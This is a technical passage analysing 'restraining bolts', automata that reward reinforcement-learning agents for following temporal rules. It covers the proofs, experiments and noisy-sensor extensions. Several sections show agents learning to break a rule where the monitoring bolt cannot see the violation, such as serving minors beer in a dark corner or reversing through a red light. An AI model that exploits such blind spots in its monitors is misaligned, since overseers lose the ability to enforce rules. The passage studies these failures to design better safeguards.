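The loop does not depend on Q-learning. In their experiments, De Giacomo's team used n-step Sarsa, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes over the next $n$ steps. Their program stores the combined state as two integers, one for $s$ and one for all the automaton states together. For neural networks, Neufeld and colleagues give each automaton state its own input, which is 1 when the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise.

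In De Giacomo's experiments, an episode ends when the automaton reaches a state that satisfies the formula, when it reaches a state from which it can no longer satisfy any formula, or after a maximum number of actions. These conditions suit rules that set a goal. A pure prohibition would need different conditions, because its compliance automaton starts in an accepting state, so the first condition would end the episode immediately.

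Rewards that arrive only when a long formula comes true can make learning slow. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals*, therefore add a further term, computed from the automaton. They give each automaton state a potential $\Phi(q)$, which is higher the fewer transitions separate it from an accepting state, and the agent receives an extra

$$F(q,q') = \gamma\,\Phi(q') - \Phi(q)$$

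at every step. At Anna's table, let "halfway" have a potential of 5 and "start" and "failed" a potential of 0, and let the potential drop to 0 when the episode ends. Serving the snack now earns an extra $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ immediately. The second delivery, whatever it is, costs 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The extra rewards cancel, so they leave the ranking of policies as it was, but the robot gets a signal after the first correct delivery. They cancel in this way for any automaton, provided the potential at the end of an episode is always zero.

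### The theorem and its proof

The main result of the 2019 paper, Theorem 6, is that learning with a restraining bolt reduces to learning in the product MDP. An optimal policy for the product MDP is therefore also optimal for the original problem, in which the agent sees $s$ and $q$ but never the fluents.

The original problem mixes a task reward for single transitions with bolt rewards for whole traces, so the proof first rewrites the task reward in the bolt's format. For each transition $(s,a,s')$ it adds the formula

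$$\Diamond\big(s \land a \land \bigcirc(Last \land s')\big)$$

with reward $R(s,a,s')$. $Last$ holds only at the final step of the trace so far, so the formula is true exactly when the agent has just made that transition. This gives a single process with history-dependent rewards, whose states are pairs $(s,\ell)$ of agent state and fluents. A policy for this process could in principle look at the fluents, which the real agent can't, so the proof allows only policies that depend on $s$ and the automaton states. In their 2018 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues admit that such a restriction may rule out policies that would earn more.

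The second step applies a theorem by Brafman and colleagues that a process whose history-dependent rewards come from LTLf or LDLf formulas is equivalent to its product with the formulas' automata. Equivalent means that matching states lead to matching successors with the same probabilities, and that matching histories receive the same rewards. An optimal policy for the product is therefore optimal for the original process too. Here the product's states are $(q_1,\dots,q_m,s,\ell)$, which still include the fluents. The formulas from the first step can be dropped because giving the reward $R(s,a,s')$ directly has the same effect. Dropping them helps because their number grows exponentially with the number of features in the agent's state.

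The third step removes the fluents. Write $q$ for the whole tuple of automaton states, and let $a$ be the action that the policy chooses in $(q,s)$. The value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

$$v(q,s,\ell) = \sum_{q',s',\ell'} P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,\ell,a)\,\big[R''(q,s,a,q',s') + \gamma\, v(q',s',\ell')\big]$$

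The reward in the brackets does not involve the current fluents $\ell$. De Giacomo and colleagues then observe that $q'$ follows from $q$ and the new fluents $\ell'$, without any need for $\ell$, and conclude that

$$P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,\ell,a) = P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,a)$$

This equation needs an independence assumption that the paper does not state. The probability on the left is a product of two factors:

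$$P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,\ell,a) = P(s',\ell' \mid s,\ell,a)\cdot[\,q' = \delta(q,\ell')\,]$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the automata move from $q$ to $q'$ on reading $\ell'$, and 0 otherwise. The argument about $q'$ shows that this second factor does not depend on $\ell$, but the first factor still can, because the current fluents may help to predict the next step. The equation holds only if the current fluents add no information about the next step beyond what $q$, $s$ and $a$ give.

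At the party, this holds for the guests' ages as long as everyone stays seated, because the robot's position then determines whom it is serving. It can fail if guests change seats. If the robot is holding a glass of wine, delivering it breaks the rule when a minor now sits at the table but not when an adult does. The bolt's fluents distinguish the two cases, but $q$ and $s$ are the same in both.

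Under the assumption, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation no longer contains $\ell$, so the value cannot depend on it. Summing over $\ell'$ gives

$$v(q,s) = \sum_{q',s'} P(q',s' \mid q,s,a)\,\big[R''(q,s,a,q',s') + \gamma\, v(q',s')\big]$$

which is the Bellman equation of the product MDP, and the proof is complete. Without the assumption, the training loop still runs, but the agent is then learning in a process that it observes only in part. A policy that remembers more than $q$ and $s$ might do better, and the theorem no longer applies.

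The TU Wien papers avoid the difficulty in how they define the fluents. Neufeld and colleagues make them a function of the state $s$ in their 2026 model, and of the state and the action $a$ in their 2025 model, so the fluents add no information beyond $s$ and $a$. However, these models don't cover a fluent that $s$ doesn't determine, such as the age of a guest who may sit anywhere.

### What the theorem promises

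Where its assumption holds, the theorem guarantees a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of the task reward and the bolt's rewards, but that policy may not follow the rule. Suppose that at Anna's table a drink earned a task reward of 20 instead of 1. Two drinks would yield $20 + 0.9 \times 20 = 38$, while a snack and then a drink would yield $1 + 0.9 \times (20 + 10) = 28$, so the optimal policy would break the rule. The bolt's reward would have to exceed about 21.1 for the optimal policy to follow it. De Giacomo and colleagues call finding the right scale for the rewards an important issue but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

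This fits De Giacomo and colleagues' disclaimer of any guarantee during or after training, but they are less careful elsewhere. In the same paper's section on implementation, they expect that with enough training the learned policy will generally satisfy the rule. In their 2018 paper, they even write that an optimal policy "is guaranteed to satisfy" the formulas. The example with the expensive drink contradicts this, as does any formula the agent cannot satisfy.

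Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum that the theorem describes. In De Giacomo's experiments, the agent always found a policy that kept the rule within the time limit, but that policy was generally not optimal. Formally confirming that an optimal policy keeps the rule would require modeling how the agent's actions affect the fluents, and the method lets designers leave out this link between the two sets of features.

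In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues prove that if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, then some policy minimizes the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. The minimum may still be above zero, for example when chance alone can cause a violation.

### How the state space grows

Each new rule multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton:

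$$|S'| = |S| \cdot |Q_1| \cdot |Q_2| \cdots |Q_m|$$

With ten guests, the automata for "exactly one drink each" and "exactly one snack each" have 1,025 states each. Combining both with a robot that has 500 states of its own gives about 525 million states. A Q-table needs separate entries for every combination that occurs, and the robot has to learn each entry from experience.

Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, the combined automaton has no interchangeable states left to merge. This assumes that each rule keeps its own reward. If one reward covers several rules, the designer may be able to shrink the combined automaton further. The theorem also means that to add a rule, the designer only has to build and minimize one new automaton and attach it to the existing combined automaton.

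Many combinations may also never occur, so Brafman's team suggest generating states only as the process reaches them. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a bolt that builds its automaton the same way during training, which avoids computing a huge automaton in advance.

The growth depends on how much history the automata must record. In the normative bolt, an immediate duty such as the alcohol rule does not enlarge the state space. The automaton for a deadline duty has two states, "not in force" and "in force", so ten such duties multiply the state space by 1,024. Neufeld and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the number of norms, and for this reason they use neural networks, which do not store a separate value for each state.

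### Keeping the bolt on after training

The learned policy chooses an action based on both $q$ and $s$. When training ends, the bolt can stop giving rewards, but it must keep reading its sensors, advancing its automata and reporting their states. The robot would serve two snacks if someone removed the bolt at Anna's table and the robot's input stayed at "start", or if the bolt failed to detect the first snack. The sensors therefore have to work as reliably in deployment as they did in training.

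In simulation this is easy, because the bolt reads its fluents from the simulator through what De Giacomo and colleagues call virtual sensors. Outside simulation, real sensors replace them. The simulator also has to model whatever matters to the rule, including features that the robot never perceives. In the party example, it has to include guests of different ages.

A normative bolt that holds only immediate duties is an exception. Its reports never change, so the trained agent would behave the same way without it.

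## Experiments in games and simulated robots

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the bolt in two games, on a Minecraft-like grid, and in a simulated version of the party. In every case the rule depends on something the agent does not perceive or cannot remember.

### Learning set-up

All the experiments use n-step Sarsa with $\gamma = 0.999$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $n = 100$. The exploration rate $\varepsilon$ means that the agent picks a random action one time in five and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. With $n = 100$, it moves its estimate for an action towards

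$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{99} r_{100} + \gamma^{100}\, Q(x_{100}, a_{100})$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_{100}$ are the rewards for that action and the 99 after it, and $x_{100}$ and $a_{100}$ are the combined state and the action that come next. In the Q-learning example at Anna's table, the bolt's reward needed a second episode to affect the estimate for the first delivery. With $n = 100$, it affects the estimates for all of the last hundred actions at once, which helps when a rule takes dozens of moves to satisfy. De Giacomo's team also used the shaping rewards computed from the automaton, and they found that the trend of the results did not depend on the exact settings.

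An episode ends once the automaton can no longer satisfy any formula, so breaking the rule carries a penalty separate from the bolt's rewards. In Breakout, the agent can no longer earn the reward for the remaining bricks. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of the bolt's rewards from the effect of ending the episode.

| Experiment | Agent's features | Bolt's features | Time limit | Score counts |
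|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks, with firing | Paddle position; ball position and direction | Which bricks remain | 5 minutes | Columns cleared in order |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks, without firing | Same | Same | 1 hour | Same |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour | Position | Colour of the current cell; whether the robot has just beeped | 3 minutes | Correct visits (target 14) |
| Sapientino, three cells per colour | Position and heading | Same | 1 hour | Correct visits (target 21) |
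| Cocktail party | Robot's position and heading; locations of items and people | Guests' identity, age and items received | 3 minutes | Correct deliveries (target 4) |
| Minecraft-like grid | Position, and heading for the robot that has to turn | Resources and tools; whether the agent has just used "get" or "use" | 5 or 15 minutes | Tasks completed (target 10) |

### Breakout

In Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the agent earns a reward for each brick it hits. Without a bolt, the agent can learn to clear the wall in any order. With the bolt, it must clear the columns from left to right. It may hit bricks in other columns, but it must not finish a column before those to its left.

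De Giacomo's team attached the same bolt to two agents. The first could move and fire straight up, and it learned to clear 24 bricks in order within five minutes. The second could only bounce the ball, and it was given an hour to learn to clear 20. The first agent only has to stand under the right column and fire, while the second has to steer the ball there.

Breakout doesn't meet the independence assumption behind Theorem 6. The ball's next position depends on whether a brick is in its path, but the agent does not perceive the bricks, and an automaton that tracks finished columns does not record individual bricks. Two situations can therefore look identical to the agent and lead to different next states. The agent learned the rule anyway, so the method can work where the theorem does not apply. The long updates may have helped, since they rely more on rewards the agent has received and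 less on its estimate for a state it only partly observes.

### Sapientino

Sapientino is an educational game in which children program a small robot to visit cells on a 5×7 grid. The grid has three cells in each of seven colours, and the robot beeps to mark a visit. The agent observes its position but not the cell's colour. One bolt requires it to visit at least two cells of each colour, with the colours in a fixed order, and another requires all three. De Giacomo's team paired each bolt with two robots, one that moves in four directions and one that has to turn before it drives. They show results for two of the four combinations, in which the agents reached the full scores of 14 and 21.

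The paper prints part of the formula for the two-cell rule. With $b$ for "the robot has just beeped" and $c_j$ for "the robot is on cell $j$ of the first colour", it joins three conditions with "and":

$$\lnot b\;U\,\bigvee_{j}(c_j \land b)$$

$$\bigwedge_{j}\Box\big(c_j \land b \to \bigcirc\Box(b \to \lnot c_j)\big)$$

$$\bigvee_{j}\Box\big(c_j \land b \to \bigcirc(\lnot b\;U\,\bigvee_{k \neq j}(c_k \land b))\big)$$

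The first condition makes the robot's first beep fall on a cell of the first colour, and the second forbids beeping twice on the same cell. The third seems intended to make the next beep fall on another cell of that colour. But the large "or" at the front means that only one of the three cells has to meet the condition, and a cell the robot never visits meets it trivially. A robot that beeps on one cell and moves on to the next colour therefore satisfies all three conditions. Changing the "or" to "and" makes things worse: every beep on the colour would then need another one after it on a fresh cell, and there are only three cells. A formula that does require two visits is

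$$\lnot b\;U\,\bigvee_{j}\Big(c_j \land b \land \bigcirc\big(\lnot b\;U\,\bigvee_{k \neq j}(c_k \land b)\big)\Big)$$

One visit per colour would give a score of only 7, so the reported 14 suggests that the program used a correct version.

### The party and the Minecraft-like grid

De Giacomo's team simulated the party in Stage, a simulator for mobile robots, and modelled it on RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. The party had two guests, two kinds of drink and two kinds of snack. After about a minute of simulation, the robot had a policy that satisfied the bolt's rules.

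The party has only two guests, so the automata for "exactly one drink each" and "exactly one snack each" need five states each. With ten guests, each automaton would need 1,025. A score of 4 means that both guests have received one drink and one snack, but it does not show whether a minor received alcohol. The evidence for compliance with that part of the rule is the paper's statement that the policy complied.

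De Giacomo and colleagues used the Minecraft-like grid to test whether an agent can be reused. They kept the Sapientino agents' state representation and learning algorithm and changed only the actions and the bolt. Each of the ten tasks is a sequence of collecting resources and using tools. The robot that moves in four directions learned all ten within five minutes, and the one that has to turn learned them within fifteen.

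In their shorter account from 2020, De Giacomo and colleagues also prohibit the agent from performing "get" or "use" in the wrong place during these tasks, for example where there is no tool. The score counts completed tasks, so it does not measure how often the agents broke this rule.

### What the plots measure

For each experiment, De Giacomo and colleagues plot the average reward during training and the score of the best policy so far, which they measure with exploration switched off. Both rise as the agent learns. Neither plot shows a violation rate, so readers cannot tell how often the agent broke rules during training or how often the final policy would fail if conditions varied.

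The team also chose each time limit so that the agent would always find a policy that followed the rule, which is partly why every experiment succeeded. To measure reliability, they would have had to fix the limit in advance and count how many runs succeeded.

The plots also don't include the same agent without a bolt. The papers describe in words what it would learn but don't give its task reward, so it is unclear how much reward the agent loses by obeying the bolt. The loss is probably small in Breakout, because every brick earns the same reward in any order and a reward delayed by 100 steps keeps 90% of its value. In Sapientino, only the bolt rewards the agent for matching colours. Of these experiments, only the party has a rule that clearly forbids something the task rewards, namely further deliveries to a guest who has already had a drink and a snack. The merchant environment in Neufeld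 and colleagues is a harder test, because the merchant gives up profit to obey.

The experiments show that an ordinary learning algorithm, given an automaton state and a reward, can learn rules that depend on past events and on features the agent doesn't observe.

### Learning a bolt from an expert

All these bolts start from a formula that a person wrote. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, instead build the automaton from examples. They assume an expert that can do a task but cannot state the rule behind it. The learner has different sensors and actions, so it may not be able to copy what the expert does. The usual alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a numerical reward function from the expert's behaviour, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere.

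The method has three steps:

1. The expert acts, and the bolt's sensors turn each run into a trace of fluents. The expert classifies each run as good or bad from its own view of the world, without knowing about the fluents.
2. Software searches for an automaton that accepts all the good traces and rejects all the bad ones.
3. The designer puts this automaton in the learner's bolt, attaches a reward to its accepting states and trains the learner in the usual way.

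The learner receives only automaton states and rewards. It never has access to the expert's states, actions or policy.

For the second step, the team used L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs a teacher that can classify any trace as good or bad and check whether a proposed automaton is correct, giving a counterexample if it isn't. Nobody knows the correct automaton here, so a program acts as the teacher, using the recorded traces. It treats a trace as good unless it was recorded as bad, and accepts the first automaton that fits the whole record. L* proposes small automata before large ones, and the team expect small ones to generalise better to new traces.

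Treating unknown traces as good is a risky default for a safety rule. If no recorded run at the party shows a minor being served wine, the learned automaton may accept a run that does. The designer therefore needs examples of the violations that matter, which an expert who always behaves well does not provide. De Giacomo and colleagues mention other possible defaults, such as classifying unknown traces at random, and stress that the method needs enough good and bad traces.

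They tested it on three games, each with an easier version for the expert:

| Game | Expert | Learner | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Fires at the bricks; has no ball | Bounces a ball; cannot fire | Clear three columns from left to right |
| Sapientino | Moves in four directions | Drives and turns | Visit red, green and blue in that order, with no wrong beeps |
| Minecraft-like grid | Jumps straight to any resource or tool | Drives and turns | Get iron, get wood, then use the factory |

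In all three cases, the learned automaton was consistent with the intended rule and the learner mastered the task. The team checked this by running the learner's policy alongside the automaton of the original formula. They report no scores or training times for the learners and say only that the results resemble those from 2019.

The tests were also easier than the general problem. The team labelled the runs with a formula it had written beforehand, so no expert had to judge them and no label could be wrong. WhiteMech's companion web page, *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, lists only one good trace per game once the steps without fluents are left out. In Sapientino this is red, green, blue, while the bad traces include blue alone and red, green, green. The software had to recover a rule that allows a single sequence, whereas "one drink and one snack each"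 allows many. According to WhiteMech, the Sapientino task reward also deducts 1 for a beep on a blank or already visited cell. The learner therefore had a reason to avoid such beeps even without the bolt, and needed the bolt mainly to learn the order of the colours.

### Physical robots

No published experiment appears to have measured how well an agent with a restraining bolt follows its rule outside simulation. De Giacomo and colleagues' results all come from simulators, though they intend their agents to move to the real world. The later work at TU Wien, including the 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues, also uses simulated worlds, such as the merchant's map and Pac-Man. *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, by Verma, Shah and colleagues, addresses one obstacle to real use, which is noise in the bolt's sensors.

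The closest test on hardware uses a different method. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) trained a policy for a six-degree-of-freedom robot arm and deployed it in a cluttered, cabinet-like space, where the arm had to reach goals under safety constraints. Their software translates a temporal formula into an automaton and looks for transitions into states from which the task can no longer succeed. The conditions for those transitions become the safety constraints, and the remaining transitions provide the goals.

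For each action, the agent then learns to estimate the expected return from reaching the goals and the worst safety value that will follow, which is negative if the agent will violate a constraint. It takes the action with the highest expected return among those whose safety estimate is above a limit, normally zero. A large reward therefore cannot make up for a predicted violation, although it can with a restraining bolt.

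Manganaris and colleagues define the task and the constraints in one formula, so their method has no separate task reward that could conflict with a rule. They also compute safety from the state the agent receives. Their robot arm experiment shows that a policy trained with an automaton can run on real hardware, but it does not test whether a robot can follow a rule that depends on information available only to the bolt.

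## Rules about features the agent cannot see

The robot at the party has to follow a rule about age without perceiving anyone's age. Its ability to do so depends on how much its own state and the automaton state together reveal about the fluents. In De Giacomo's simulated party they reveal enough, because every guest has a fixed seat. They may not reveal enough if guests move around, and a real bolt may also detect the guests' features incorrectly.

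### The information condition

The agent's inputs carry enough information if the current fluents $\ell$ do not help to predict what comes next once the automaton states $q$, the agent's own state $s$ and its action are known. The proof of Theorem 6 presents this as a consequence of how the automata move, but it is an extra assumption about the environment. The simplest case in which it holds is when $q$ and $s$ determine the fluents, as they do when seats are fixed.

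The condition can also hold when the agent knows nothing about the fluents. Suppose the robot leaves each drink on a counter, and a random guest later takes it. Who is at the counter now doesn't affect who will take the drink, so knowing the current fluents wouldn't help the robot, and neither would a better memory. The condition means only that the robot loses nothing by acting on its present inputs. Those inputs may not be enough for it to follow the rule, so it may still serve minors.

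De Giacomo and colleagues state a related assumption, that the agent's features and the fluents together follow fixed transition probabilities. They call it quite loose because a designer can always add fluents until it is true. But the agent does not perceive the added fluents either, so each one is another hidden feature that might help predict the next step.

### One guest at three parties

A small example shows what happens when the condition fails. The robot serves one item to one guest, who is a minor with probability 1/2. Serving beer earns 1 and serving juice earns 0.4. The bolt deducts 10 for beer served to a minor, which leaves the robot with −9. There is no discounting. A robot that knew the guest's age would serve beer to adults and juice to minors, and would earn on average

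$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

At the first party, minors always sit at the same table. The robot's state includes people's locations, so it can learn from the penalties to serve juice at that table and beer elsewhere. It earns the full 0.7 without representing age.

At the second party there is only one table, and each episode brings a new guest who is equally likely to be an adult or a minor. The robot's input is the same in both cases. Serving beer to everyone earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-9) = -4$ on average, so the robot's best policy is to serve everyone juice, which earns 0.4. This policy keeps the rule, but it is best only because minors are common. If a fraction $p$ of the guests were minors, beer for everyone would earn $1 - 10p$, which is more than juice earns whenever $p$ is below 0.06. With 5% minors, the robot's best policy is to serve beer to everyone, including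 the minors.

At the third party, minors come in through the left door and adults through the right, and then the guest sits down at the only table. The robot sees the guest at the door one step before it chooses a drink. When it chooses, its state contains only a guest at a table. A robot that remembers the door earns 0.7, while one that acts only on its current state has the same problem as at the second party and earns 0.4. The automaton state does not help, because the automaton for the alcohol rule stays in its start state until somebody breaks the rule.

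| Party | Information condition | Best without memory | Best with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors have their own table | holds | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Random age, no cue | fails | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cue at the door, gone at the table | fails | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The third party conflicts with Theorem 6 as De Giacomo and colleagues state it. They define the problem as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where a policy can use the whole sequence of $q$ and $s$ so far. The best such policy earns 0.7. According to the theorem, the agent can find an optimal policy by learning in the product MDP, where policies depend only on the current $q$ and $s$. The best of those earns 0.4. The example satisfies all the paper's stated assumptions. The robot's own process is an ordinary MDP, since a guest at either door is at the table one step later.

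Two steps of the proof fail in this example. First, after Lemma 5, De Giacomo and colleagues replace policies that use the history of $q$ and $s$ with policies that use only their current values, "without loss of generality". This would be harmless if the policy could also see the current fluents, but when it can't, the history may contain clues to them, and here the policy does 0.3 worse without it. Second, the proof drops $\ell$ from the transition probabilities. At the table, beer leads to a violation with probability 1 if the guest is a minor and 0 if not, but the product MDP uses 0.5 for both.

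The second party also fails the condition, but the theorem's conclusion still holds there because the robot has no clue to remember. The condition is therefore sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related result in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. A reward machine is an automaton whose transitions carry rewards, and a labelling function maps the world to the fluents it reads. They show that seeing the true fluents would not change how an agent behaves if it perceives the full state of the environment, since it could work out the fluents itself. Seeing them can change its behaviour if it perceives only part of the state, as in a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Their example has two hidden states, one of which holds for the whole episode, and the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches that state.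 Without the fluents, the agent can only guess and is right half the time, whereas an agent that sees them knows the state after its first action and is right from then on.

### Memory, a larger automaton or more sensors

The agent can solve the problem at the third party with memory, either by keeping its last few states as extra input or by using a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step. Memory does not help at the second party, because there is no clue to store.

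Letting the robot remember whether the bolt has made a deduction can also give it a new reason to break the rule. Suppose the guest of unknown age orders sixteen drinks. Serving only juice earns $16 \times 0.4 = 6.4$. Serving one beer to learn the guest's age from the bolt's response, and then the right drink fifteen times, earns $-4 + 15 \times 0.7 = 6.5$ on average. The best policy therefore starts with a beer, even though there is an even chance that the guest is a minor.

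A second remedy is to have the bolt's automaton record the missing fluent. The alcohol rule's own automaton will not do this. Software that minimizes it merges any states that differ only in the guest's age, because age alone doesn't affect whether the trace keeps the rule. The designer can instead load a second formula,

$$\Diamond(Last \land m)$$

with a reward of zero. Here $m$ means that the guest to be served is a minor, and the formula is true exactly when $m$ holds at the current step. Its automaton has two states, and the bolt reports which one it is in. The robot can then earn 0.7 at all three parties, provided the bolt recognises the guest's age before the robot hands over the drink.

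Recording fluents in this way makes the designs of the agent and the bolt less separate. The robot now receives the guests' ages, which it did not receive with the original bolt, and each recorded fluent doubles the state space. Someone also has to compare the bolt's features with the agent's to find which fluent is missing, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

Giving the robot its own camera and age classifier has the same effect on its reward. It would then not need the bolt for this fact, but it would no longer be the cheap robot with simple sensors that De Giacomo and colleagues had in mind.

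### A bolt that misreads the guests

All of this assumes that the bolt reads the fluents correctly. Suppose the bolt's camera makes random mistakes at the first party, where the robot can tell minors by their table. If the bolt detects only one in ten violations, beer for a minor earns $1 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0$ on average, less than juice, so the robot still follows the rule. False alarms do more harm, because if the bolt mistakes one adult in ten for a minor, beer for an adult also earns 0 on average and the robot serves juice to everyone.

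Mistakes that follow a pattern harm compliance more than random ones. If the camera never recognises minors in one dark corner, serving them beer there earns a reward of 1 every time, so the robot learns to do it.

In 2021, Verma and colleagues at Arizona State University built a bolt for fluents whose truth is uncertain. The bolt receives an image, and a separate classifier for each fluent estimates the probability that it is true. At 0.5 or above, the bolt treats the fluent as true and updates its automaton. If the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9, the bolt also deducts a penalty for that fluent. They usually set the penalty below the reward for satisfying the formula, so that the agent still gains something by satisfying it with low confidence. The aim is for the agent to follow the rule in a way that the bolt can observe.

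Verma's team leaves the automaton unchanged and computes the cost separately. Building the two confidence levels into the automaton would turn a transition that depends on $n$ fluents into $2^n$ transitions.

The bolt was tested on the Atari game Breakout and on a 6×6 grid where the agent loses 1.5 points per step and earns 100 for reaching a green square. PPO, A2C and DQN are standard learning algorithms for neural networks.

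| Rule | Algorithm | Average reward | Highest possible | Rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the edge of the grid | PPO | 79.5 | 94 | yes |
| Stay on the edge of the grid | A2C | 63.6 | 94 | yes |
| Stay on the edge of the grid | DQN | 74.4 | 92 | yes |
| Avoid the top-right corner | A2C | 80.7 | 82 | yes |
| Avoid the top-right corner | DQN | 79 | 82 | yes |
| Visit the top-right corner exactly once | PPO | 77.8 | 92 | yes |
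| Visit the top-right corner exactly once | A2C | 74.5 | 92 | yes |
| Visit one of two corners, exactly once | A2C | 78.4 | 92 | yes |
| Breakout: clear the left column | DQN | −240 | not given | no |

These results are weak evidence that a bolt works despite noise. Verma's team judged compliance by inspecting the policies and reported no violation rates. They did not train an agent with perfect classifiers for comparison, so the gap between the average and the highest possible reward may have nothing to do with noise. The step counts are also hard to reconcile with the rewards. The PPO agent on the edge took 90 steps on average, which should subtract 135 points, more than the agent gets for reaching the goal. The classifier for the top-right corner worked perfectly, so the rules that involve only that corner did not test a bolt under noise.

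In Breakout, the agent failed to learn the game after 2.8 million frames. Verma's team tested only one algorithm and one rule, so the cause could be the bolt, the reward scale or the learning algorithm. They planned to try others.

The most informative rule is the one the agent could satisfy at either the top-right or the bottom-left corner for the same reward. The classifier for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, so a visit there either incurred the low-confidence penalty or did not register. If satisfying the rule earned 10 points and the penalty were 4, for example, the top-right corner would yield 10 points and the bottom-left at most 6. The agent went to the top right, which requires no notion of being watched because the better-observed corner yields more reward. Verma's team give this explanation too, but without a run in which both classifiers worked equally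 well, one cannot rule out that the top-right route was just more convenient.

This preference is useful when the rule sets a goal, because the agent ends up where the bolt can confirm success. With a prohibition, the same calculation can make it best for the agent to break the rule where the classifier is less accurate, because a violation scored below 0.5 carries no penalty. The grid experiments could not reveal this problem because the only forbidden corner had the perfect classifier.

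### Reporting a probability instead of a state

The bolt sends the agent both a reward and an automaton state, and a misread fluent can corrupt either one. Li and colleagues study only errors in the state. Their agents receive correct rewards during training but never see the true fluents, so they have to estimate the automaton state from a model that labels the fluents imperfectly. A designer could train a bolted agent the same way, with exact rewards from the simulator and a state report as noisy as the one it will receive in the real world.

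Li and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the state. The naive method takes the most likely fluents as true and advances the automaton, so one error can put it in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. The second keeps a probability $b(q)$ for each automaton state and updates it at every step:

$$b'(q') = \sum_{q}\sum_{\ell} b(q)\,P(\ell)\,[\,\delta(q,\ell) = q'\,]$$

Here $P(\ell)$ is the probability the model assigns to the fluents $\ell$. The square bracket is 1 if the automaton moves from $q$ to $q'$ on reading $\ell$, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues call this independent belief updating, because it treats each reading as fresh evidence. The third method, temporal dependency modelling, trains a neural network to predict the automaton state directly from everything the agent has observed.

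The first two methods can go wrong in ways that matter for safety. In one test, a robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. If it digs at a spot with an estimated 0.3 probability of holding gold, independent updating gives a probability of 0.3 that it now has gold. A second dig there raises the probability to 0.51, and $k$ digs raise it to $1 - 0.7^k$, although digging again doesn't change whether the spot holds gold. The robot trained with independent updating dug at the same spots repeatedly and then went to the depot. The robot trained with the naive method dug at a nearby spot with an estimated 0.6 probability of holding gold, got pyrite, and left at once.

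In another test, an agent drove along a road to fetch a package and was penalized, after a delay, for running a red light. Its only camera faced forward. With the naive method, the agent learned to reverse through the intersection, even on red. It could not see the light while reversing, and since the light was probably not red, the estimated automaton state recorded no violation. This happened even though the agent trained on correct rewards throughout. With independent updating, the state estimate reflected the risk of a violation, and the agent waited for green.

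The agents with temporal dependency modelling did well in all four test environments, nearly matching agents with access to the true fluents. Agents with a memory but no automaton made little progress in any of them. This is a reason to doubt that memory alone is enough, though a weaker one for bolts, whose agents would still receive the automaton state. In the three larger environments, the best method's network learned from 2,000 episodes labelled with the true automaton states, and a new rule needs a new network. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from, and violations may well be among them.

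How far to trust a single reading depends on how common the fluent is. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through a case in which a sensor is right 99% of the time, both when a coffee machine is present and when it is absent. Only 2 of the grid's 108 cells contain one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is genuine is

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

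A bolt that checks for minors among mostly adult guests would have the same problem. If the agent then bumps into a wall twice and stays on that cell, independent updating raises the estimate from 0.65 to 0.96 without any new information. In the paper's experiments, this still did little practical harm.

The same paper also presents a method for learning the automaton itself from noisy readings. A fixed threshold can be brittle here. With sensors whose detections are right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the method could learn nothing. At this noise level, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five, because with longer rules fewer successful runs produced a record without errors. The method also assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode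 has ended in success or failure.

The newest work relies on general-purpose AI models. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to detect which fluents hold in each picture. They contrast this approach with *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, a 2025 method that learns the labelling function from human-labelled examples and then treats its predictions as correct. Their method instead keeps a probability for each automaton state and uses background knowledge about which events must come before others and which fluents occur together. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, one mistaken sighting of an open drawer no longer completes the task.

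The table gives the share of successful episodes on two tasks for a simulated robot arm.

| Task | Labels taken as true | Independent updating | With background knowledge | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and a window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Probabilities alone did not help here, and independent updating did slightly worse than taking the labels as true. The improvement came from the background knowledge, but on the second task it made up less than half of the gap to true labels. That task depends on recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, the features the vision-language model recognised least reliably.

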